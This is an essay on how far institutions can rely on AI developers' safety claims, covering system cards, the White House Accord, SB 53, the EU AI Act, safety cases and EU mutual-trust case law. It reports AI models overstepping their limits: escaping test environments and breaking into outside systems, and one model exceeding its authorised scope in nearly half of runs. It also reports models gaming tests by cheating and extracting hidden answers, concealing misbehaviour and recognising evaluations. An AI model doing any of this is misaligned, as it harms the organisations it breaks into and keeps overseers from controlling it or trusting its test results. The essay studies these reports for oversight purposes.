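# Relying on AI developers' safety attestations when no law enforces them

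## What a safety attestation is and what law normally adds to it

A safety attestation is a statement a developer makes, for others to act on, about the safety of an AI model, safeguard or practice. Frontier developers, which build general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art, publish such statements with most major releases. The statements usually appear in a system card, a long document in which the developer describes a model, reports the tests it ran before release and assesses the remaining risk.

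Government agencies, hospitals, insurers and other AI companies read these documents when they decide whether to permit, buy, insure or build on a model. In older industries, a regulator or a court can usually act if a manufacturer's safety claim turns out to be false. For AI models, that kind of enforcement is recent and patchy, and many of the statements in a system card have none.

### One attestation and three roles

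Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, contains a typical safety attestation. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tracks how far each model could do the work of AI researchers, because a model that did so might speed up AI development beyond anyone's ability to manage it. In the card, Anthropic states that Opus 5.5 "remains far from substituting for" the company's research scientists and engineers, and that internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development that could be due to AI. It adds, in one short sentence, that external testing produced findings consistent with this determination.

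The developer here is Anthropic, which makes the statement and holds nearly all the evidence for it. The verifier, a person or body other than the developer that checks an attestation, is whoever carried out the external testing. The relying party is whoever acts on the statement, such as a bank that gives Opus 5.5 access to its software, or an insurer that covers the bank.

The sentence about external testing names no tester and gives no method or result, so the relying party has only the developer's word that a verifier agreed. Developers can disclose more, and Anthropic sometimes does. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a November review of a newer Anthropic card, lists a section containing a report on the model's capabilities by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, so readers of that card at least know whom to ask.

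Other statements in the Opus 5.5 card depend on further documents. Anthropic gives a "low" rating to the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports that rating with eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the seventh is that Anthropic's own threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic lists as one limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which can hardly count as verification because Claude is the product being assessed. A customer who acts on the "low" rating is therefore relying on the card, the argument in the risk report, and internal evidence that the customer will never see.

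The card also describes safeguards. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help synthesize known chemical and biological weapons (a level it calls CB-1) but not novel ones (CB-2), and it is deploying the model with the expanded biological safeguards it already uses on Claude Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the safeguards on that model prevent it from performing certain tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Whether the safeguards work reliably is a separate claim from whether the model has the dangerous ability, so a relying party could accept one claim and doubt the other.

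### Relying is different from believing

Relying on a statement means acting, or skipping a check, because of it. Belief is neither necessary nor sufficient. A bank's security team may believe everything in the card, but it is hardly relying on the card if it still runs its own attacks on the model before connecting it to customer accounts. An insurer that doubts the card but has no means of testing the model is relying on the card if it writes the policy at the ordinary premium anyway. A firm that agrees with the card but would have bought the model without reading it is not relying on the card.

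A simple calculation shows how the two come apart. Let *p* be the relying party's probability that the statement is false, *L* the loss it would suffer by acting on a false statement, and *c* the cost of a check that would reveal the falsehood in time. The check is worth its cost when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two firms are each 95% confident that a safeguard works, so *p*, the chance that it fails, is 0.05. A proper test costs $50,000. A small publisher that would lose $200,000 if the safeguard failed has an expected loss of $10,000 and can sensibly skip the test. A hospital group that would lose $10 million has an expected loss of $500,000 and should run it. Both firms are equally confident in the attestation, but only the publisher has good reason to rely on it without testing. This calculation leaves out harm to outsiders, which matters a good deal for AI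 because a firm that counts only its own losses will skip checks that the public would want it to make.

### What legal enforcement supplies

Company accounts are a useful comparison because investors rely on them every day without inspecting the books. The law backs the accounts of a listed American company in four ways.

**Compulsory access to evidence.** The Securities and Exchange Commission can demand the company's records and question its officers under oath, so the company cannot choose which documents the investigator sees. An outside tester of an AI model normally sees only what the developer agrees to show. Compulsion is possible in AI too. The blog AI Central reports in *Incumbent Advantage* that the US Federal Trade Commission disclosed an investigation on 30 September 2026 and plans to compel testimony from executives of OpenAI and Anthropic and from METR. If that is right, the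 investigators will be able to question a verifier as well as the developers.

Law normally adds an authority that decides whether a statement was false. When a company and its critics disagree about the company's financial accounts, a court can settle the dispute, and both sides must accept its finding. If an outside researcher disputes Anthropic's assessment that a risk is "low", each side can publish its view, but anyone relying on the assessment must judge between them, usually with less expertise than either.

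Law normally adds a **penalty** for false statements, such as a fine, a ban from office or a prison term. It can apply even if the statement harmed nobody. Without a penalty, the main consequence of a false attestation is damage to the developer's reputation, which happens only if someone finds out.

Law normally gives people harmed by a false attestation a remedy. For example, investors who lost money on false accounts can sue to recover it, whereas a fine paid to the state would not compensate them.

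Each of these changes a term in the calculation above. The threat of a penalty lowers *p* because it gives the speaker a reason to be truthful and to check before speaking. A remedy lowers *L* because the relying party can recover part of its loss. Compulsory access lets one authority do a check that thousands of relying parties would otherwise each have to pay for, and an authoritative finding spares them a dispute over what the check showed. When all four are missing, the relying party faces a higher *p* and bears all of *L* and *c*.

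Even when fully enforced, penalties deter only lies and carelessness, and much of the uncertainty about AI models has other causes. A developer that has sincerely misjudged its model will publish a false statement however large the fine is.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The most prominent recent promise about AI safety in the United States has almost none of this backing. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". (Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president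 Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

The text fits on one page apart from the signatures. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of it. Each company should have four layers of control and audit:

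1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing from outside.
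4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work, receives reports from the teams and auditors, and sees to it that the company fixes what they find.

Recent incidents prompted the words about hacking. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents of their own.

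Lawyers and former officials have mostly written about what the Accord lacks. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it contains no penalty, assigns no federal agency to supervise and sets up no government certification. The third layer depends on the word "independent", which the signatories left undefined. They set no qualifications for auditors, no testing methods and no rule against an auditor whom the company picks and pays. They also didn't promise to publish the audits, and this omission matters most to a relying party. The auditor's report goes to the board, so the public may hear only the company's account of it, which would be another attestation, much like Anthropic's sentence about external testing.

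*Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, disputes the strength of the promise itself. Its author used to negotiate agreements with companies for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for national security risks. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The article argues that the Accord fails that test, partly because of its wording: the signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers, which nobody could show to be false. The only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards.

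The text is slightly stronger than this suggests, because near the end the signatories write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". An outsider could in principle find out that a company has no external auditor. But the commitment had no date, so a company without an auditor could always answer that it was still looking for one.

Defenders of the Accord can reasonably describe it as a step toward outside checks and possibly legislation. The heads of six large companies accepted in writing that management should not be the only judge of whether its own controls work, and National Law Review describes the four layers as a possible model for later legislation. The signatories wrote that it may "over time" make sense to turn the steps into law. Zuckerberg said in a post, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry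 Leaders* (2026), that the commitments should give people more confidence in the technology. How much more confidence they should give depends on whether any company changed its practices. AI Central claims that every signatory already operated all four layers before signing. If so, the Accord gave relying parties no new protection.

The commitments that followed cast some doubt on that claim. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories to discuss implementation, and the White House announced dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place, all by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, by which date each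 company "will aim" to have had an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the Accord. Companies that already had all four layers running would hardly need to agree to form a team and hire an auditor, though the announcement may only mean that they will adapt what they have.

The dates fix one weakness, because outsiders can now tell whether a company is late. But the order is odd, since auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they would presumably audit against. A committee of each company's own board is to review the company's compliance. The reported milestones include no penalty and no duty to publish.

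Trump had also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials on 4 October. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the force's job as coordinating federal policy and writing a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. The law firm does not list policing the Accord among the force's tasks.

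### The duties that do bind

Some laws do apply to frontier developers. Crowell & Moring mention a wave of state laws that require transparency plans, incident reports and, in Illinois, safety audits, as well as new California laws on validating AI auditors. Congress is considering a similar federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. Three statutes matter most to whether a safety attestation is true.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar publication and incident-reporting duties. The European Union's AI Act provides more access by letting the European Commission demand documents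 from the provider of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model. The Commission can also fine a provider that answers a request with misleading information.

| | Applies from | Access to evidence | Who decides | Maximum penalty | Compensation for people harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | An auditor the company chooses | The company's board committee | None | None |
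| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Mandatory publications and incident reports | A court, if the state attorney general sues | $1 million per violation | None under the Act |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Mandatory publications and incident reports | A court, if the state attorney general sues | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None under the Act |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties 2 August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers 2 August 2026 | Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model | The Commission, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None under the Act |

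The last column is empty. Anyone harmed by a false attestation must rely on the general law of deception, contract and negligence.

California's ban on false statements is also limited in scope. It covers Anthropic's rating of catastrophic misalignment risk as "low", but not the statement in the same system card that Opus 5.5's results on child safety and mental health were comparable to its predecessor's. That statement doesn't concern catastrophic risk, which California defines as starting at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Even for the rating, the good-faith exception means that a developer can be badly wrong about its model without being liable, if its mistake was reasonable.

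## Stating the claim so that it can be checked

To check a statement, readers need to know what would make it false. The wording of the White House Accord gave them little indication of this. Most safety attestations are more definite, but many omit a detail on which their truth depends. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. It also notes that public information about AI tests rarely includes the precise test conditions.

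### What a checkable claim contains

A checkable claim identifies the model version, the property, the threshold, the test conditions, the date and whoever stands behind the claim.

Versions matter because one product name often covers several models. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied both the final checkpoint, which is the model at the end of training, and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. The two could respond differently to a dangerous request. A developer's statements may also leave out some models. The risk processes in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework apply to models deployed externally but only "in some cases" to models deployed internally, so a regulator can't assume that they cover a model that only OpenAI's staff use.

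The claim should be about the same property that was tested. Brundage and colleagues call a conclusion about a whole system or company an "abstraction error" when it rests on a test of one component. For example, a developer may show that its model refuses dangerous requests without showing that thieves could not copy the model and remove the refusals.

A threshold separates acceptable results from unacceptable ones, and developers sometimes make it vague. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of Google DeepMind's safety policy. Version 2.0 had a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. In version 3.0, the company removed the example and the dates and referred only to "historical rates". An outsider who measured a doubling could have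 held Google DeepMind to the older wording, but under the new wording the company could reply that it doesn't consider a doubling substantial.

Other thresholds depend on what competitors release. Meta's applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a dangerous scenario. Meta's statement that a model is below the threshold could therefore become true because a competitor released something equally dangerous, without any change to Meta's model.

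The date matters because developers keep changing their systems after release. Brundage and colleagues write that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an assumption stops holding.

Readers can learn from a signature who will answer for a mistake, but they should also be able to see who else had a say in the text. METR could publish its post on Sol only after OpenAI's communications and legal team approved it. METR says that both sides informally understood this as a check for confidential material, and that it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

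### Two results that change with the test conditions

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person would need. METR had difficulty measuring Sol's time horizon because Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same set-up. By METR's definition, a model cheats when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score such attempts.

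| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

Depending on the scoring rule, Sol falls either somewhat below or far above Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which The Decoder points out had earlier reached at least 16 hours. METR considers none of the three values robust. Only five of the 228 tasks in its suite are designed to take 16 hours or more, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

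A company that wants to delegate honest work to Sol should look at the lowest figure. A security team has some reason to worry about the higher ones, because finding and exploiting bugs is a useful skill for an attacker. The statement "Sol has a time horizon of 11 hours" is incomplete unless it includes the scoring rule.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, depend just as heavily on the harness. A harness is the software that presents the tasks to a model and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing Astra. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. It scored 99.9% on the Provider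 Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

Even those two numbers aren't quite comparable, because Astra got the lower score at maximum reasoning effort and the higher one at the "high" setting. With both harnesses at "high", the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%. With reasoning effort at "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter.

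The claim soon appeared without this condition. OpenAI's launch announcement gave the 99.9% score in a sentence that didn't name the harness. Press coverage then compared that score with Sol's 7.8%, as TNW describes in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, where it admits to making the same comparison. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

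Both of Astra's scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. For a safety attestation, the Provider Adapter score is often more important, because customers and attackers will use whatever set-up works best.

A developer could underestimate what a model can do by testing it with the wrong settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI investigated because the original score seemed too low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. A developer has less reason to investigate a low score on a test of dangerous ability, because that result is welcome. Any claim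 that a model can't do something should therefore state the harness, the reasoning effort, and how hard the testers tried to get a better result.

### Facts, states, promises and judgements

Different kinds of claim need different evidence, however precisely they are stated, and developers often put several kinds in one paragraph. In Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, the sentence about external testing reports a past fact, the description of biological safeguards concerns a present state, and the "low" risk rating is a judgement. Safety policies also contain promises about the future.

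"We ran this test" is a claim about the past. A verifier can check it against logs, transcripts and the testimony of whoever ran the test, and later events can't make it false. It can still mislead if the developer ran ten tests and reported only the best result, so a verifier should ask the developer for a list of every test it ran.

A claim that a safeguard is on can become false overnight. A verifier has to examine the live system, by inspecting its configuration or by sending requests the safeguard should block. Testing a copy the developer prepared for evaluators doesn't establish what customers are getting. Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous automated monitoring for things that change this quickly.

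No one can verify "we will pause if the model becomes too dangerous" when a developer says it, but a reader can check whether the trigger and the action are definite enough for someone to notice a breach later. Whether the developer is likely to keep its word is a separate question that depends on its record and incentives. Stelling and colleagues credit Meta with an explicit commitment to "stop development" of a model whose risks it can't adequately reduce. In February 2025, xAI committed to having external teams test its safeguards, but by August its policy said only that it "may" give outside teams unredacted versions of its publications, so withholding them would not breach the policy.

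A developer or evaluator that judges a risk to be low can give its reasons and the conditions under which it would change its mind, even though no log entry can settle whether the judgement is right. METR did this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model. It called the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors because the model's time horizon was between 75 and 350 minutes and there had been no risk-critical changes to its architecture, its training incentives or what it could access and act on. If OpenAI later connected the model to powerful new tools, a reader would know to reassess the judgement.

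METR's conclusion that Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's risk policy was weaker, because none of its time-horizon values for Sol were robust. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It disclosed this, so readers who distrust OpenAI's scores know which part of the judgement to discount.

### Safety cases and where they break

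In a safety case, the developer of a reactor or an AI model sets out the full argument that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting, and attaches the evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

One common format links a claim to its evidence through an explicit argument. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't give a novice meaningful help with breaking into a company's network, and its evidence is that the model solved only 4 of 50 hacking exercises. To connect the two, the developer has to argue that the exercises cover the steps of a real break-in, that a model useful to a novice would have solved many more of the exercises, and that the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance. A sceptic can then dispute a specific premise, for example by showing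 that the exercises leave out the step where novices usually get stuck.

AI safety cases sometimes leave out the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues found this in a template from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The template supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence and doesn't explain why that evidence is enough.

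Claims can also look independent when they aren't. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case for a company called RobotCorp and lists its "defeaters", or reasons part of the argument might fail. One is that two claims about what the model can't do both rest on the same kind of proxy test, which measures a stand-in for the ability of concern. If two tests each had a 10% chance of missing a danger and their errors were independent, both would miss it only 1% of the time. If they shared one flawed method, both could miss it close to 10% of the time.

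Another defeater concerns the claim that RobotCorp has identified all the remaining risks. Employees who keep using AI agents may change their behaviour in ways nobody can foresee, and according to the paper's table, neither more evidence nor better arguments would solve this. A developer in that position need not abandon the case, but it should state the problem as an open assumption so that a relying party can decide whether to accept it. RobotCorp relies heavily on controls such as oversight, so a flaw in the argument that its model is incapable weakens the case less than it would if the company had no other protection.

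Feakins and colleagues' broadest complaint is that in AI safety cases, developers treat a model as safe because they tested it before release and found nothing wrong. In aviation, they argue, safety comes from engineering decisions made throughout development, and testing is only one step. The comparison is a little harsh on AI developers, who have fewer design decisions to cite because they train their models instead of assembling them from parts they understand. But they can, for instance, change how they train a model to limit its knowledge of biological weapons, and could cite that decision in the safety case.

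Finding nothing wrong is especially weak evidence if a model might be hiding something. METR noted that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported this, because a company that notices such things would probably notice worse ones. METR could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since those models might have learned to evade detection. A clean record could therefore mean that a model is safe or that it conceals its behaviour well. METR thinks that distinguishing the two requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release evaluation does not provide.

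Some researchers doubt that safety cases are worth writing. Ryan Greenblatt, whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks that they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team told to argue that its model is safe will tend to find reasons why it is. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case starts at the beginning of development and gathers evidence about risk until the system is retired. That is a good answer if developers work this way, but a relying party who sees only the finished document may struggle to tell whether they do.

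### How developers' published frameworks score

Many frontier developers publish the kind of safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve of these for the organisation SaferAI in December 2025 and revised their results in 2026. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and sorted them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

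Each framework received a score of 0% (no mention), 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. "We may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher first scored governance and another scored the remaining areas, then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. The overall score is a weighted average.

The scores were poor, ranging in the revised version from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic (originally 35%), with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best provision on every criterion would reach 54%, so most could improve a great deal by adopting provisions that already exist. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify.

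The companies did little better on third-party verification. None scored above 25% for letting outsiders vet its methods for testing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic scored highest for having outsiders repeat the tests, at 50%, followed by OpenAI at 25%, but both kept discretion over whether to involve outsiders at all. Promises of external audits were more common. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for committing to annual audits. Anthropic scored 75%, although its auditors would check only whether it followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write its framework, so G42's score deserves some caution.

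Every company scored zero on one criterion because none had committed to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and publish them without suppression. The terms under which METR evaluated Sol show why this matters to outsiders.

These scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. A company could score badly because it didn't publish its excellent practices, or score well by promising audits even if it then hired an incompetent auditor. Anthropic's score also applies to a policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026 with one that no longer commits it to pause unilaterally.

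Developers can reasonably argue for loose wording, because nobody yet knows which safeguards will work on future models, and a company that commits itself too early may be stuck with a bad rule. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible language suits a framework meant to help a company learn, but it is much less useful to outsiders who want to hold the company to its word. A developer can keep most of the flexibility by making firm commitments and publicly explaining any changes to them, as Anthropic did in February.

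### Rewriting a vague sentence

When OpenAI launched Astra, it wrote that "Astra is our most aligned model". The sentence contains no measure of alignment, so it is hard to know what would make the claim false. If Astra turned out to lie more often than Sol, OpenAI could answer that Astra was better at understanding what users want.

OpenAI did offer one piece of evidence, a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised scope. It built the test after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Without production safeguards, Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%.

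This is much better than the slogan, but the comparison leaves unclear whether Astra also ran without safeguards, and it omits the number of runs. If a model never fails in *n* independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That limit is about 10% after 30 runs without a failure and 0.3% after 1,000.

With invented details filling the gaps, OpenAI could have written:

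> Between 1 and 20 August 2026, we ran our scope test 1,000 times on the release version of GPT-6 Astra, at maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards. It never acted against a target outside its written authorisation. We expect this version to do so in fewer than 1% of such runs. We will withdraw this statement if an outside evaluator finds 16 or more violations in 1,000 new runs. OpenAI's head of safety signed this statement on 1 September 2026.

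A single contrary entry in the logs would disprove the report about August. The 1% figure is a prediction, and the number 16 makes it testable because an evaluator would see 16 or more violations less than 5% of the time if the true rate were exactly 1%. The statement covers only one version of Astra, so OpenAI would have to repeat the test after changing the model.

A bank deciding whether to give Astra access to its network would find this claim far more useful than the original sentence. The bank would still have to consider whether Astra stayed within its scope because it recognised a test, since METR had seen Sol reason about its evaluation environment. The new claim is also much narrower than the original. It leaves out deception, flattery and every other kind of misalignment, so a customer who cares about those would need a separate claim for each.

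## When courts presume that another party can be trusted

A bank could pay an evaluator to repeat OpenAI's scope test on Astra 1,000 times, but it could hardly do this for every statement in every system card it uses. Courts likewise constantly act on the decisions of foreign judges and officials whose work they have no time to repeat. In several areas they apply a presumption of trust, which lets the relying party treat a statement or a system as sound until someone shows otherwise. That showing, called a rebuttal, can defeat the presumption in one case or altogether.

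Under a presumption, the relying party checks a statement only when evidence suggests that *p*, the chance that the statement is false, is higher than usual. Otherwise, it saves *c*, the cost of a check. This is sensible if *p* is normally low and somebody else is likely to notice when it rises.

### Mutual trust between EU states

Under the Dublin system, an EU state can return an asylum seeker to the member state where he first arrived. Under a European arrest warrant, a court in one member state surrenders a suspect or convicted person to another state. In both cases the sending authority must presume that the receiving state respects fundamental rights, so it doesn't normally inspect that state's prisons, courts or asylum offices. In *The principle of mutual trust and the protection of fundamental rights*, Rizcallah (2023) describes this presumption as an inference from a supposedly known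 fact, that all member states share the EU's basic values, to an unknown one, such as how a particular prison treats its inmates.

The presumption began as a legal requirement, regardless of whether judges trusted their foreign colleagues. *The Court of Justice of the European Union's Mutual Trust Journey* (Willems, 2019) traces it in criminal law to a 2003 ruling on double jeopardy. The EU's Court of Justice held that a suspect who had settled with prosecutors in one country could not be tried for the same facts in another, and reasoned that this necessarily implied trust between the two justice systems. In a 2009 study that Willems quotes, researchers who had interviewed practitioners concluded that the trust "was simply assumed to exist".

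Several institutions make up for the checks that national courts skip. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds every member state when it applies EU law, and people mistreated in a member state can turn to its courts. Rizcallah points out that the EU's institutions don't have to presume that states obey the law. The Commission or another member state can take a state to the Court of Justice for a breach. National courts can skip the check partly because other institutions have both the job and the power to do it.

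In *N.S. v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide how far the presumption extended. N.S., an Afghan asylum seeker, was fighting his transfer from the United Kingdom to Greece. According to the parties, almost 90% of the people who entered the EU illegally in 2010 came through Greece, which could not cope with the arrivals.

The judges accepted that states should normally trust one another. Otherwise several countries might have to examine the same person's claim, and applicants could shop around for the most generous country. A minor breach of the asylum rules therefore does not justify stopping a transfer. But EU law rules out a conclusive presumption, one that no evidence can defeat. A state must stop the transfer when it "cannot be unaware" of systemic deficiencies that give substantial grounds for believing the person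 would face a real risk of inhuman or degrading treatment.

The Court of Justice of the European Union added that a state's ratification of human rights treaties can't by itself prove that the state observes them. By the same reasoning, a company's signature on the White House Accord is weak evidence that the company follows it.

Belgium, Italy and Poland had argued that states lack the means to assess each other's compliance. The judges disagreed, because plenty of information about Greece was already available. Non-governmental organisations had published regular and unanimous reports, the UN refugee agency UNHCR had written to the Belgian minister, and the Commission had evaluated the Dublin system. A sending state doesn't have to investigate for itself, but it must take competent observers' findings into account.

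### How long the presumption can outlast the evidence

Belgium and the European Court of Human Rights trusted Greece with asylum seekers for longer than they should have. In the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of EM (Eritrea)) v Secretary of State* (2014), Lord Kerr describes how the European court, which sits in Strasbourg and is separate from the EU, changed its mind. In 2008 it rejected a challenge to a transfer to Greece, although UNHCR had already advised states to suspend such transfers. Belgium sent another asylum seeker there in June 2009. In January 2011 the Strasbourg court held that Belgium had violated his rights, because by then many reports had consistently described the failings of Greece's asylum procedure and Belgium knew of them.

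The 2014 case concerned four people whom the British government wanted to return to Italy. One of them, a refugee known as AE, said that after an earlier return she had been homeless in Milan and that men had repeatedly raped her in a squat. The Court of Appeal thought all four had an arguable case but ruled against them because it read *N.S.* as requiring proof that Italy's whole system was deficient.

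The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reading. Lord Kerr called a rule based only on systemic failures arbitrary, since people can be treated terribly in a country whose system generally works. A claimant must show that he or she personally faces a real risk, and evidence of systemic failings is one way to do that but isn't required. The court still applied a "significant evidential presumption" that Italy obeys the law, so the claimants needed solid evidence, and it sent the four cases back to a lower court to examine that evidence. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result for asylum transfers in 2017, in a case about a person whose mental health was at risk.

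A customer of an AI company could be in a similar position. If a hospital shows that a model's safeguards fail in the hospital's own software, it has good reason to stop relying on them there, and it shouldn't first have to prove that the developer's whole testing programme is unsound.

The Supreme Court was also careful about what it inferred when UNHCR criticised Italy but didn't call for a halt to all transfers. Lord Kerr thought the omission was obviously significant, but accepted that it wasn't a clean bill of health. Readers should be equally careful with an evaluator's report that raises concerns about an AI model but doesn't tell the developer to withhold it.

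### The two-step test for arrest warrants

The Court of Justice was slower to allow exceptions for arrest warrants. EU law lists the grounds on which a court may refuse to surrender someone, and a risk to fundamental rights isn't among them. Bonelli and Correia de Carvalho (2024) write in *No need to look, trust me!* that the trust in the early rulings seemed blind or fully automatic.

The change came in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Pál Aranyosi and Robert Căldăraru* (2016). A German court in Bremen had to decide whether to surrender Aranyosi to Hungary and Căldăraru to Romania, where a court had convicted him of a road-traffic offence. The Bremen court knew that the European Court of Human Rights had found, in four judgments on one day in 2014, that Romania's prisons were overcrowded, dirty and poorly heated. The Romanian court could not say which prison would hold Căldăraru.

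According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, a court in this position must look for a general deficiency, which may affect the whole prison system, certain groups of people or certain prisons. The evidence must be "objective, reliable, specific and properly updated", such as court judgments or reports by the Council of Europe or the UN. Even if many Romanian prisons are bad, the court must also determine whether there are substantial grounds to believe that this particular man would face inhuman treatment.

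The court must then ask the other country for details of where and how it would hold the man, and the country has to answer, by a deadline if the court sets one. If the risk remains, the court postpones the surrender. If nobody can rule out the risk within a reasonable time, the court decides whether to end the procedure. This exchange makes the test more useful than a yes-or-no rule, because the party that wants to be trusted has to supply the missing facts. A customer with doubts about a system card can send the developer similar questions, but the developer usually has no duty to reply.

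In *Minister for Justice and Equality v LM* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union extended the test from prisons to courts. Ireland had received three warrants for a Polish man at a time when Poland was weakening the independence of its judges. The judges held that a court must refuse surrender if the person faces a real risk of losing the right to an independent tribunal. But general evidence about Poland's judiciary was not enough. The Irish court also had to consider the man's personal situation, the offence and the facts behind the warrants. Bonelli and Correia de Carvalho note that the Irish courts ultimately surrendered him, and that Ireland's Supreme Court remarked that the test was not easy to apply.

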